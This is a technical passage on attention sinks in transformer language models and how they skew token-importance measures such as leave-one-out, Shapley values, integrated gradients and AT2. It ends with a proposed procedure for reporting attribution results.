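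Another method in the same paper keeps only recent tokens but recomputes their keys and values from scratch for each new token. This deprives the model of the same words as eviction does, yet perplexity stays low, about the same as when the cache keeps four initial tokens. The effects differ because recomputation makes the oldest remaining token the first token of a new, shorter text, so the model can form a sink there.

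Training also changes the size of the effect. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text. With the initial tokens in the cache, the two models had nearly the same perplexity on a book, 18.05 and 18.01. When the cache held only recent tokens, perplexity rose to 27.87 in the ordinary model and to 1,235 in the one with the sink token. The sink token is the same in every text, so it carries no information about the book.

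### Removing the BOS token at inference

Deleting the BOS token from the input gives equally varied results. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying how they handled the BOS token and document boundaries. They tested the models on 100 texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, with and without a BOS token at the start.

| Training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without | Loss with BOS | Loss without | Rise in loss |
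|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal mask, no BOS token | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary causal mask, BOS always at position 1 | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 | 4.87 |
| Attention within documents, BOS before each document | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 | 0.01 |
| Attention within documents, BOS always at position 1 | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 | 5.11 |

*Sink rates are for the first position. The model in the first row had only an end-of-text marker in training, which doubled as its BOS token in the test.*

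The last column gives the BOS token's leave-one-out score, measured on the average loss. The four models predict text almost equally well with the token in place, but their scores are either 0.01 or about 5, depending on how the token was introduced in training.

The score also has little to do with how much attention the token attracts. The models in the second and third rows have similar sink rates, 91% and 83%, but the rise in loss is nearly 500 times as large in the second as in the third. The model in the third row has learned to use other first tokens as sinks, so when one is deleted it switches to the next. A deletion score close to zero can therefore mean that the model used the sink but has a substitute for it.

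Large models can also have a substitute for the BOS token. Peng and colleagues found that leaving this token out raised the loss of Llama-3.2-1B by only 0.10.

A deletion score from a short prompt may also understate the BOS token's effect in a long one. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B, the model in their one-word edit test, increasingly long prompts that asked it to add numbers, and measured how widely the tokens' final-layer vectors spread around their average. The vectors were more spread out with the BOS token than without it, and the gap grew with prompt length.

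### How leave-one-out and Shapley values divide the credit

A simple invented example shows how these effects affect a ranking. Suppose three content tokens add 1, 2 and 3 to the output, but only if the first token is present. The full output is 6, and without the first token it is 0.

Leave-one-out scores each token by how much the output drops when only that token is removed. The content tokens score 1, 2 and 3, and the first token scores 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the actual output, because each content token's contribution is counted in its own score and again in the first token's score.

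Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid the double counting. A token's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the tokens one at a time. The content token worth 3 adds its 3 points to the output only when the first token is also present, so whichever of the two is added later gets the credit. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets 1.5. Splitting the other content tokens' points the same way gives the first token a total of 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.

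The first token gets half of the total credit, no matter how many content tokens there are. In a prompt of 1,000 words that all depend on the first token, that token would get as much credit as all the words together.

The result changes if a second token can also serve as the sink, so that the content tokens count as long as at least one of the two sinks is present.

| Token | Leave-one-out, one sink | Shapley, one sink | Leave-one-out, two sinks | Shapley, two sinks |
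|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Substitute sink | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Content token worth 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Content token worth 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Content token worth 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Leave-one-out now gives both sinks a score of zero, although deleting both together would reduce the output to zero. This resembles the result for the models in Barbero and colleagues' table whose loss barely rises when the BOS token is missing.

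In both versions, the content tokens keep their order. Without its sink, a real model produces bad predictions rather than an output of zero. Losing the sink affects Shapley values more than leave-one-out scores. For a prompt of 500 tokens, leave-one-out needs 501 runs of the model, and only one of them lacks the first token. Shapley values use many subsets of the prompt, and about half of them lack it. If the model depends on that token and the method removes tokens by blocking them, about half of the evidence about every content word comes from a model that no longer works properly. LIME, which also alters random subsets, has the same problem to the extent that its subsets leave out the first token.

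### Gradients along a path from zero

Gradient methods don't remove tokens, but integrated gradients comes close, because its path usually starts from an input of all zeros. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, argue that sinks distort the result. They compute

$$\text{IG}_t = x_t \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t}\, z(\alpha X)\, d\alpha,$$

where $X$ contains the input vectors of all tokens, $z$ is the logit of the target word and $\alpha$ scales the whole input from zero to full size. A token's score is the length of the vector $\text{IG}_t$.

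In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B predicts that a person is "liberal". The length of the ordinary gradient at the real input highlights "Columbia", but integrated gradients gives much higher scores to the earliest tokens, which obscures "Columbia". Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients at several points on the integration path. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$, the gradients were large and concentrated on early positions, and they declined roughly exponentially with distance from the start. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, they were often largest for function words such as "and". Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern at small $\alpha$ to attention sinks.

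They didn't test this by removing the sink, and there are reasons to doubt that the sink is the whole explanation. When $\alpha$ is zero, every token in a LLaMA model has the same vector, so all attention scores are equal and no sink exists. At $\alpha = 0.01$, normalization partly restores the differences between tokens, so a sink could form, but one would have to check the attention weights to know.

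A smooth decline over many positions also looks more like the effect of the causal mask, which favours early tokens even when attention is uniform. A sink at the first token should produce a single peak there. The size of the gradients could also come from normalization, which divides each vector by its length, so a change of a given size has a larger effect on a short vector than on a long one.

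The way Liu and colleagues turn vectors into scores may add to the problem. Integrated gradients usually adds up the entries of $\text{IG}_t$, so positive and negative entries can cancel. Their version uses the vector's length instead. A token with the entries 3 and −3 would score 0 with the sum and about 4.2 with the length, so large gradients near the baseline can raise a score even if their net effect is zero.

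Their benchmark results don't settle the matter either. For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The table shows the results on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context.

| Model | Random ranking | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Best method of Liu and colleagues |
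|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.55 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.81 |

*More negative scores are better.*

Integrated gradients did much worse than the simpler gradient × input in LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B, but equally well in the Qwen models. The Qwen models also have sinks, so a sink alone isn't enough to make the method fail. On a translation task in Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients did best. *GrAInS* (2025) also found it the most reliable of three gradient methods for choosing the tokens used to steer a model's behaviour.

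It is odd that a method that favours early tokens scores badly on this test. If it ranked the first token at the top, and zeroing that token broke the model, the log-probability would drop sharply and the method would look excellent. One possible reason is that a LLaMA model still has a sink after the first token's input vector is zeroed. The model has no bias terms, so a zero vector at position 1 stays zero in every layer. Its key and value are also zero, so its attention score is 0 for every query. In LLaMA2-7B, many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, so 0 could still be among the highest. Xiao and colleagues point out that a token with an all-zero key and value is equivalent to adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a head assign unused attention to that token.

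The choice of replacement affects the benchmark. Liu and colleagues repeated it with each model's padding token instead of the zero vector, avoiding the BOS and end-of-sequence tokens because these can act as sinks. The ranking of methods held up in LLaMA and Qwen. But in Gemma-3 1B, every method scored −0.80 or −0.81 on LAMBADA, compared with −0.63 for a random ranking, so the test no longer distinguished between the methods. In Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients no longer ranked first on the translation task.

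### Direct measurements of the first token's score

The most informative measurement of a first-token score outside attention weights comes from relevance propagation, which traces an output or an internal activation back through the network and divides it among the input tokens. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method to 128 randomly chosen feedforward neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the texts, cut to 128 tokens, on which each neuron was most active. In the later layers, the BOS token received most of the attribution. They suspected a connection with attention sinks and excluded the token from all their other analyses.

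This version of relevance propagation treats attention weights as constants and ignores the path through queries and keys, so the BOS token's score doesn't include the effect of drawing attention away from other tokens. The token's large share must come from what its value vectors add over many layers, even though each vector is usually short. But this result is for neurons inside the network, and Arora and colleagues don't report the BOS token's share of the final output.

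There is even less evidence on occlusion and Shapley values. None of the studies discussed here reports a separate score for the first token under either method, so the credit example has no direct counterpart in real data. This may be partly because researchers often remove the relevant tokens before reporting results. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), for example, excludes punctuation and formatting markers from its attribution scores to reduce noise.

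The closest substitute is a test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a sentence containing a password in a long, irrelevant passage and asked Llama-2-7B for the password. They then measured the share of each method's total score that went to the relevant parts of the prompt, defined as the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. The methods included TokenSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, AtMan, which perturbs attention to a token, and two gradient methods. Even with the shortest passages, more than half of the total score went to irrelevant tokens. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score.

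This test doesn't measure the effect of a first-token sink, because the prompt begins with the system prompt. A method that gave its entire score to the first token would get a perfect result, unless the researchers excluded that token. The test is more relevant to sinks in the middle of a text. Zhang and colleagues report that the misplaced scores fell mostly on common function words and on breaks between sentences and paragraphs. However, their heat map of this comes from AT2, which builds its scores from attention weights, so it isn't evidence that deletion-based scores land on the same tokens.

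The decline with length also looks worse than it is. Suppose a passage has 100 relevant tokens, and each scores ten times as high as an irrelevant token. The relevant tokens receive 67% of the total score when there are 500 irrelevant tokens and 20% when there are 4,000, although every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one in both cases.

### Is a large deletion effect an error?

A high deletion score for a sink measures a real causal effect, because the model fails without its sink. This is the information a cache designer needs. But readers of a heat map usually want to know about the token's content, and it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence about that.

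A causal effect also depends on what the original is compared with. Llama-2 fails if its first tokens drop out of the cache but works well if it can recompute the remaining text without them. Both are real effects of losing the same words, so there is no single effect of removing them. If a model always receives a BOS token, deleting it measures the effect of a situation that no user's prompt would create.

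A large effect also doesn't show what the token was doing. Zhu and colleagues cite work that treats the sink as a no-op and more recent work that argues it encodes structured, global information that shapes the output. A model could fail without the token in either case.

The distinction between role and content matters most when the first token is an ordinary word. Suppose a Llama model reads "France has its capital in" without a BOS token. Deleting "France" removes the country's name and also moves the sink to "has". Replacing "France" with "Spain" changes the country but should leave the sink in place, so a fall in the probability of "Paris" would be due to the word's content.

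## How can token importance be measured when a sink is present?

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the ranking and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the first token, the rescaled weight of any other token is

$$b_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-\alpha_i}.$$

The filter for NLLB-200 does the same with every token that isn't a word. Rescaling makes heads and prompts easier to compare, but it hides how much attention was left to divide. The missing factor appears when one writes a head's output as Fu and colleagues do, ignoring the first token's short value vector:

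$$o_i \approx (1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j\ge 2} b_{ij}\,\tilde v_j .$$

Suppose one head gives the first token 0.98, "France" 0.012 and "capital" 0.008, while another gives them 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. The rescaled weights are 60% and 40% in both heads, but if the value vectors are the same, the second head's output is 30 times as large. The rescaled weights alone therefore don't show which head is nearly idle. Averaging over heads before rescaling avoids this problem, because nearly idle heads then contribute little to the average.

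The formula also assumes that the first token's value vector adds nothing. Fu and colleagues tested this by setting the vector to zero after the model had stored its keys and values, so the sink had already formed. They zeroed it in all heads, then only in heads where the first token received more than 0.75 of the attention on average.

| Model | Heads changed | Average of nine benchmarks | MMLU |
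|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.36 | 75.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 64.10 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong sink heads only | 70.38 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 65.90 | 74.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong sink heads only | 67.09 | 79.05 |

Changing all heads lowers the MMLU score by 25 points, which is not negligible, although it has been described that way. The drop is more consistent with Cunningham and Muça Cirone's finding that erasing the first token's value vector raises perplexity. The assumption that this vector contributes little does hold in the strong sink heads. Most of the damage in Qwen3-8B probably comes from the other heads, where the first token receives less attention but its value vector matters. Importance measures that exclude the first token in every head miss that contribution.

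### Sinks that a first-token filter misses

Filtering out the first token removes the sink from an importance ranking only if the sink is at that position. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tested this by replacing one token of a text with an end-of-sequence token at different positions. The inserted token became the strongest sink in 88–95% of evaluations of an ordinary model. When it was not at the start, the first position was no longer the dominant sink. A prompt that joins several documents can contain end-of-sequence tokens, in which case a first-token filter would leave the strongest sink in the ranking. The filter would also miss the secondary sinks that appear thousands of tokens into a long solution.

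It is safer to search every position for the highest average received attention, as *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* does. Near the end of a text, this average covers only a few positions, so the search skips tokens with fewer than $T/8$ positions after them. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the search skips roughly the last 125.

Fu and colleagues suggest identifying sinks by looking for tokens that combine high attention with a short value vector, since high attention alone isn't enough. Evidence from image tokens supports the value vector criterion. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* ranked the tokens of each image in Qwen3-VL-8B by several properties and checked what share of the top $k$ were sinks, where $k$ was the number of sinks in the image. The share was 99% when tokens were ranked by shortest value vector and 23% when they were ranked by shortest key.

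The rule can fail in text. Common words also had short value vectors in BERT, so the rule could mistake a frequent word that is relevant to the answer for a sink. Some real sinks have long value vectors, and the rule would miss those.

### When the excluded token carries information

Many analysts exclude a whole list of delimiters. This removes most of the known sinks, but it can also remove tokens through which the model gets information about the text. *SepLLM* (2024) presents a method that compresses each segment of a text into the separator that ends it, so the model can drop the segment's other tokens from its cache. In a test that hides one fact in a long text, models using this method retrieved the fact in most scenarios. The method of Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the initial and most recent tokens, could not do the task.

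If a prompt contains the sentence "The password is 4172." and the model later attends to the full stop, the full stop could be a sink, or it could hold a summary of the sentence. The retrieval result shows that separators can carry such a summary when the model has to rely on them. It is less clear how often they do so in an unmodified model, although Fu and colleagues note that punctuation often gathers information from preceding tokens and so can't always serve as a pure sink.

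*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that sink-like attention has almost no effect on the output in models whose layers all have full attention, but contributes to it in Gemma-4. Excluding a fixed list of tokens when measuring token importance may therefore be harmless in one model but discard something important in another.

One could test whether a particular full stop carries information by replacing its value vectors with their average over full stops in other texts. This keeps what is constant about the token and removes what is specific to the sentence. If the probability of "4172" falls sharply, the full stop carried information and belongs in the importance ranking.

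A similar problem arises when the first token is an ordinary word. In "France has its capital in", excluding position 1 removes the word that matters most. An analyst can put a BOS token in front of the prompt, which moves "France" to position 2. In models without a BOS token, another constant token might work, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* found that a sink forms at the first position even when no BOS token is there. The extra token changes the input, so the analyst should check that the model still gives the same answer.

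### Holding the sink in place during perturbation

For perturbation scores, the corresponding remedy is to keep the first token in every altered input, because some models work badly without it.

In the earlier example of credit division, Shapley values gave half of the credit to the first token. If that token is always present, each content token adds the same amount whichever other content tokens are missing. Leave-one-out and Shapley values then both give the three content tokens scores of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to the full output of 6. However, the first token gets no score, so the results can't show how much the output depends on it.

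*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, for example, used LIME with 500 altered versions of each input to explain two Llama models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers replaced words with a padding token instead of deleting them, so every remaining word kept its position. They never replaced the BOS token or the markers that structure a conversation, and they left these tokens out when they compared scores. The main text describes punctuation as excluded too, but according to the notes on the exclusion list, the main experiments kept it because it may reflect how the model reasons. If punctuation was kept, LIME could still replace a full stop that served as a sink.

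Replacing a whole sentence with padding may create a new sink, because it produces a run of identical tokens, and Yona and colleagues found that long runs of a repeated word become sinks. Replacing single words at random is less likely to do this because it produces mostly short runs. Using other words from the same text as substitutes would avoid runs, but each substitute adds its own content, so one would have to average the results over several substitutes.

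### Excluding a token is different from holding it fixed

Holding a token fixed changes the calculation that produces the other tokens' scores, while removing it from a finished heat map leaves those scores unchanged. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much this difference can matter by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions with short answers. This model sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward blocks.

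| Part of the input | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Tokens of the chat template, including BOS | 36% |
| The model's own earlier output | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

*Shares of the summed absolute scores, as reported by Nguyen.*

Integrated gradients assigned 36% of total importance to the template tokens. Much of this went to the BOS token, and Nguyen attributes this to the token's role as a sink. The method can therefore favour the sink even though it doesn't use attention weights directly. Dropping the template tokens and rescaling raises the question's share from 25% to 39% but doesn't change the ranking of the remaining tokens.

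Nguyen holds a token fixed by giving it its real vector along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so its score is exactly zero. When Nguyen fixed the model's earlier output this way, the new ranking of the prompt's tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the top five tokens of the two rankings overlapped by 56% on average. The experiment didn't fix the BOS token separately, but the same technique would work for it and would keep the sink's input intact near the baseline, where all the other vectors are close to zero.

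The percentages in the table are rough. Integrated gradients scores should add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the real input. In this model, the median gap between the scores' sum and that change was still 47% of the change after 200 steps, mainly because the model switches abruptly between feedforward blocks along the path from the baseline to the real input.

### Learning how much each head should count

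Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a different approach with AT2 (Attribution with Attention). They keep the attention weights but learn from ablations how much to trust each head. For a source $s$, which can be a single token or a sentence, the score is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s).$$

Here $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention from the generated tokens to the source in head $h$ of layer $l$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the generated ones. The coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ is the same for every text. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

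Training proceeds as follows.

1. The model generates answers for 2,000 examples.
2. For each example, the researchers make 32 random ablations, blocking attention to each token of the passage with a probability of one half.
3. They record the probability of the original answer under each ablation.
4. They adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the tokens left in place correlate as strongly as possible with that probability, expressed as log-odds.

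AT2 first needs about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. The main alternative fits a separate linear model to ablations of each text and needs at least 32 forward passes per text for similar quality. AT2 therefore saves computation after roughly 2,000 texts.

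Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring the drop in the answer's log-probability, and by correlating the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. Across four datasets of questions and news summaries, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 performed about as well as the text-specific method did with many ablations. It also did well when the sources were the written reasoning steps of a DeepSeek model. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so they don't seem to depend much on the kind of text.

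Removing passages with low AT2 scores also improved the model's answers on HotpotQA, where the answer requires two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. The improvement was larger than with scores from averaged attention or from 32 ablations per text.

AT2 has an advantage when a sink is present because it uses the raw attention weights, without rescaling. If a head gives 0.98 of its attention to the BOS token, its weights on the passage are small, and the head adds little to the score of any word. The score therefore reflects how little attention the head gives the passage, which is information that rescaling would discard.

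AT2 handles sinks inside the passage less well because each coefficient applies to a whole head, not to a kind of token. Suppose heads A and B both give a comma a weight of 0.40, but head A gives the number "21" a weight of 0.30 and head B gives it 0.02.

| Coefficients | Score of "21" | Score of the comma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each head (plain average) | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1 for head A, 0 for head B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
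| 1 for head A, −1 for head B | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The useful head also attends to the comma, so ignoring head B isn't enough. AT2 can remove the comma only by subtracting one head from another, which works if their attention to such sinks rises and falls together. This apparently doesn't always succeed, since the heat map in which Zhang and colleagues found misplaced scores on function words and sentence breaks came from AT2.

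The results also depend on how the researchers define an effect. They trained AT2 on ablations that block attention and then tested it on ablations, whereas averaged attention and gradients had no such training. This comparison is reasonable if blocking attention measures what the user cares about, but a test that replaces words would be more independent. The BOS token was not among the sources in these experiments, and it should remain excluded. If it were included, about half of the training ablations would block it, and the coefficients might end up fitted mainly to predict whether the model still had its sink.

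### Models with a built-in sink

Newer models often have another outlet for surplus attention, which changes what their attention weights mean. In GPT-OSS, the learnable sink is a number $s$ in the denominator of each head's softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(s) + \sum_{n\le i}\exp(z_{in})},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the attention score before the softmax. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model discards the share that goes to $s$ before it multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and doesn't rescale the rest. The weights on real tokens therefore sum to less than 1.

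After excluding the sink, the analyst must decide whether to rescale the remaining attention weights so that they sum to one. The raw weights are the right choice for measuring contribution, because they are the ones the model uses. The rescaled weights show how a head divides its attention among the remaining tokens, but they make a nearly inactive head look fully active.

Excluding the sink from attention rollout makes the scores shrink with every layer. Suppose the weights on real tokens sum to 0.4 in each layer. With the residual connection counted as half, the total shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per layer, so after 24 layers the rollout scores sum to only 0.0002. Rescaling the attention weights before adding the residual part restores the total to 1, but it still gives attention half the weight when only 40% of it went to real tokens. It is better to add the residual part first and then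 divide by 0.7, so that the residual connection counts for 71% and attention for 29%.

The first token can still receive surplus attention in a model with a learned sink term. Fu and colleagues report that it can receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model with such a term. They give no figure, and elsewhere they describe this type of model as having no sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports the same behavior in some heads of its test model. For these models, Fu and colleagues recommend adding the first token's weight to that of the sink term when estimating how active a head is.

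GPT-OSS may keep a first-token sink as well as its sink term because the sink term has no value vector, so it can't add a constant to a head's output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the model still relies on massive activations at the BOS token to do that. This is only a hypothesis, but the paper did measure first-token sinks in the 20-billion-parameter version. Their strength alternated between layers, probably because every other layer has a short attention window. *Before Attention Sinks Form* therefore checks the effect of its interventions on GPT-OSS only in layers with full attention.

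Models with gates pose a different problem. Their attention weights still sum to 1, but the gate scales the result afterwards. Token $j$ contributes

$$a_{ij}\,(g_i \odot v_j)\,W_O$$

to the output of a head, where $g_i$ is the gate at position $i$. If the gate is a single number per head, one can simply multiply the weight by it. A head that gives "France" 0.50 with a gate of 0.02 then counts for less (0.01) than a head that gives it 0.10 with a gate of 0.80 (0.08). An attention map without the gates would suggest the opposite.

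| Design | Examples | Weights on the text's tokens | How active a head is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Llama 3, Qwen3 | Sum to 1 | 1 minus the first token's weight |
| Learned sink term | GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 | Sum to less than 1 | 1 minus the weights of the sink term and the first token |
| Gate | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 | Sum to 1 | The gate, reduced further if a sink remains |

*The last column follows Fu and colleagues and treats the first token's value vector as negligible.*

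Gates weaken the sink, as Qiu and colleagues showed, but they don't necessarily move it. In the end-of-sequence test described above, the inserted token was still the strongest sink in 71–99% of evaluations of the gated model, although the attention it received fell by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. Gates also reduced the effect on gradient scores without removing it. When the inserted token was elsewhere in the text, gradients at the first position's value vector were amplified about 6-fold with gates and 24- to 29-fold without them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* concludes that one has to measure the sink in each trained model, because having a gate doesn't determine whether a model has one.

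### A reporting procedure

No single correction works in all these cases, but a report on token importance can give readers enough information to judge the effect of a sink. Four steps provide most of that information.

1. State which effect the score measures, on exactly which output, and which tokens stay fixed. The details matter more than one might expect. When Nguyen explained the same predicted word through its log-probability instead of its logit, the two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.57.

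2. Search all positions for sinks and report their share of the attention separately from the ranking. For the toy head, one would write that the BOS token received 70% of the attention and that "France" received half of the rest. In models with a sink term or gates, report those values too, and keep layers with short windows apart from those with full attention.

3. Show the ranking with and without the first token, and say whether the rescaling took place before or after averaging over heads. If the first token is an ordinary word, add a version with a BOS token in front of it. Treat delimiters the same way, since a reader can ignore a full stop in a ranking but can't recover one that the analyst has removed.

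4. Check the ranking by intervention. Keep the sinks in place, replace the highest-ranked words, and measure the change in the score named in the first step. Use the model's original answer for this, because a newly generated answer would be a different output. Then replace the same number of randomly chosen words for comparison. In Nguyen's experiment, removing tokens in order of their scores had a larger effect than removing them in random order for 91% of the predicted words. A ranking that does no better than random order on this test shouldn't be used as an explanation, however plausible its top words look.
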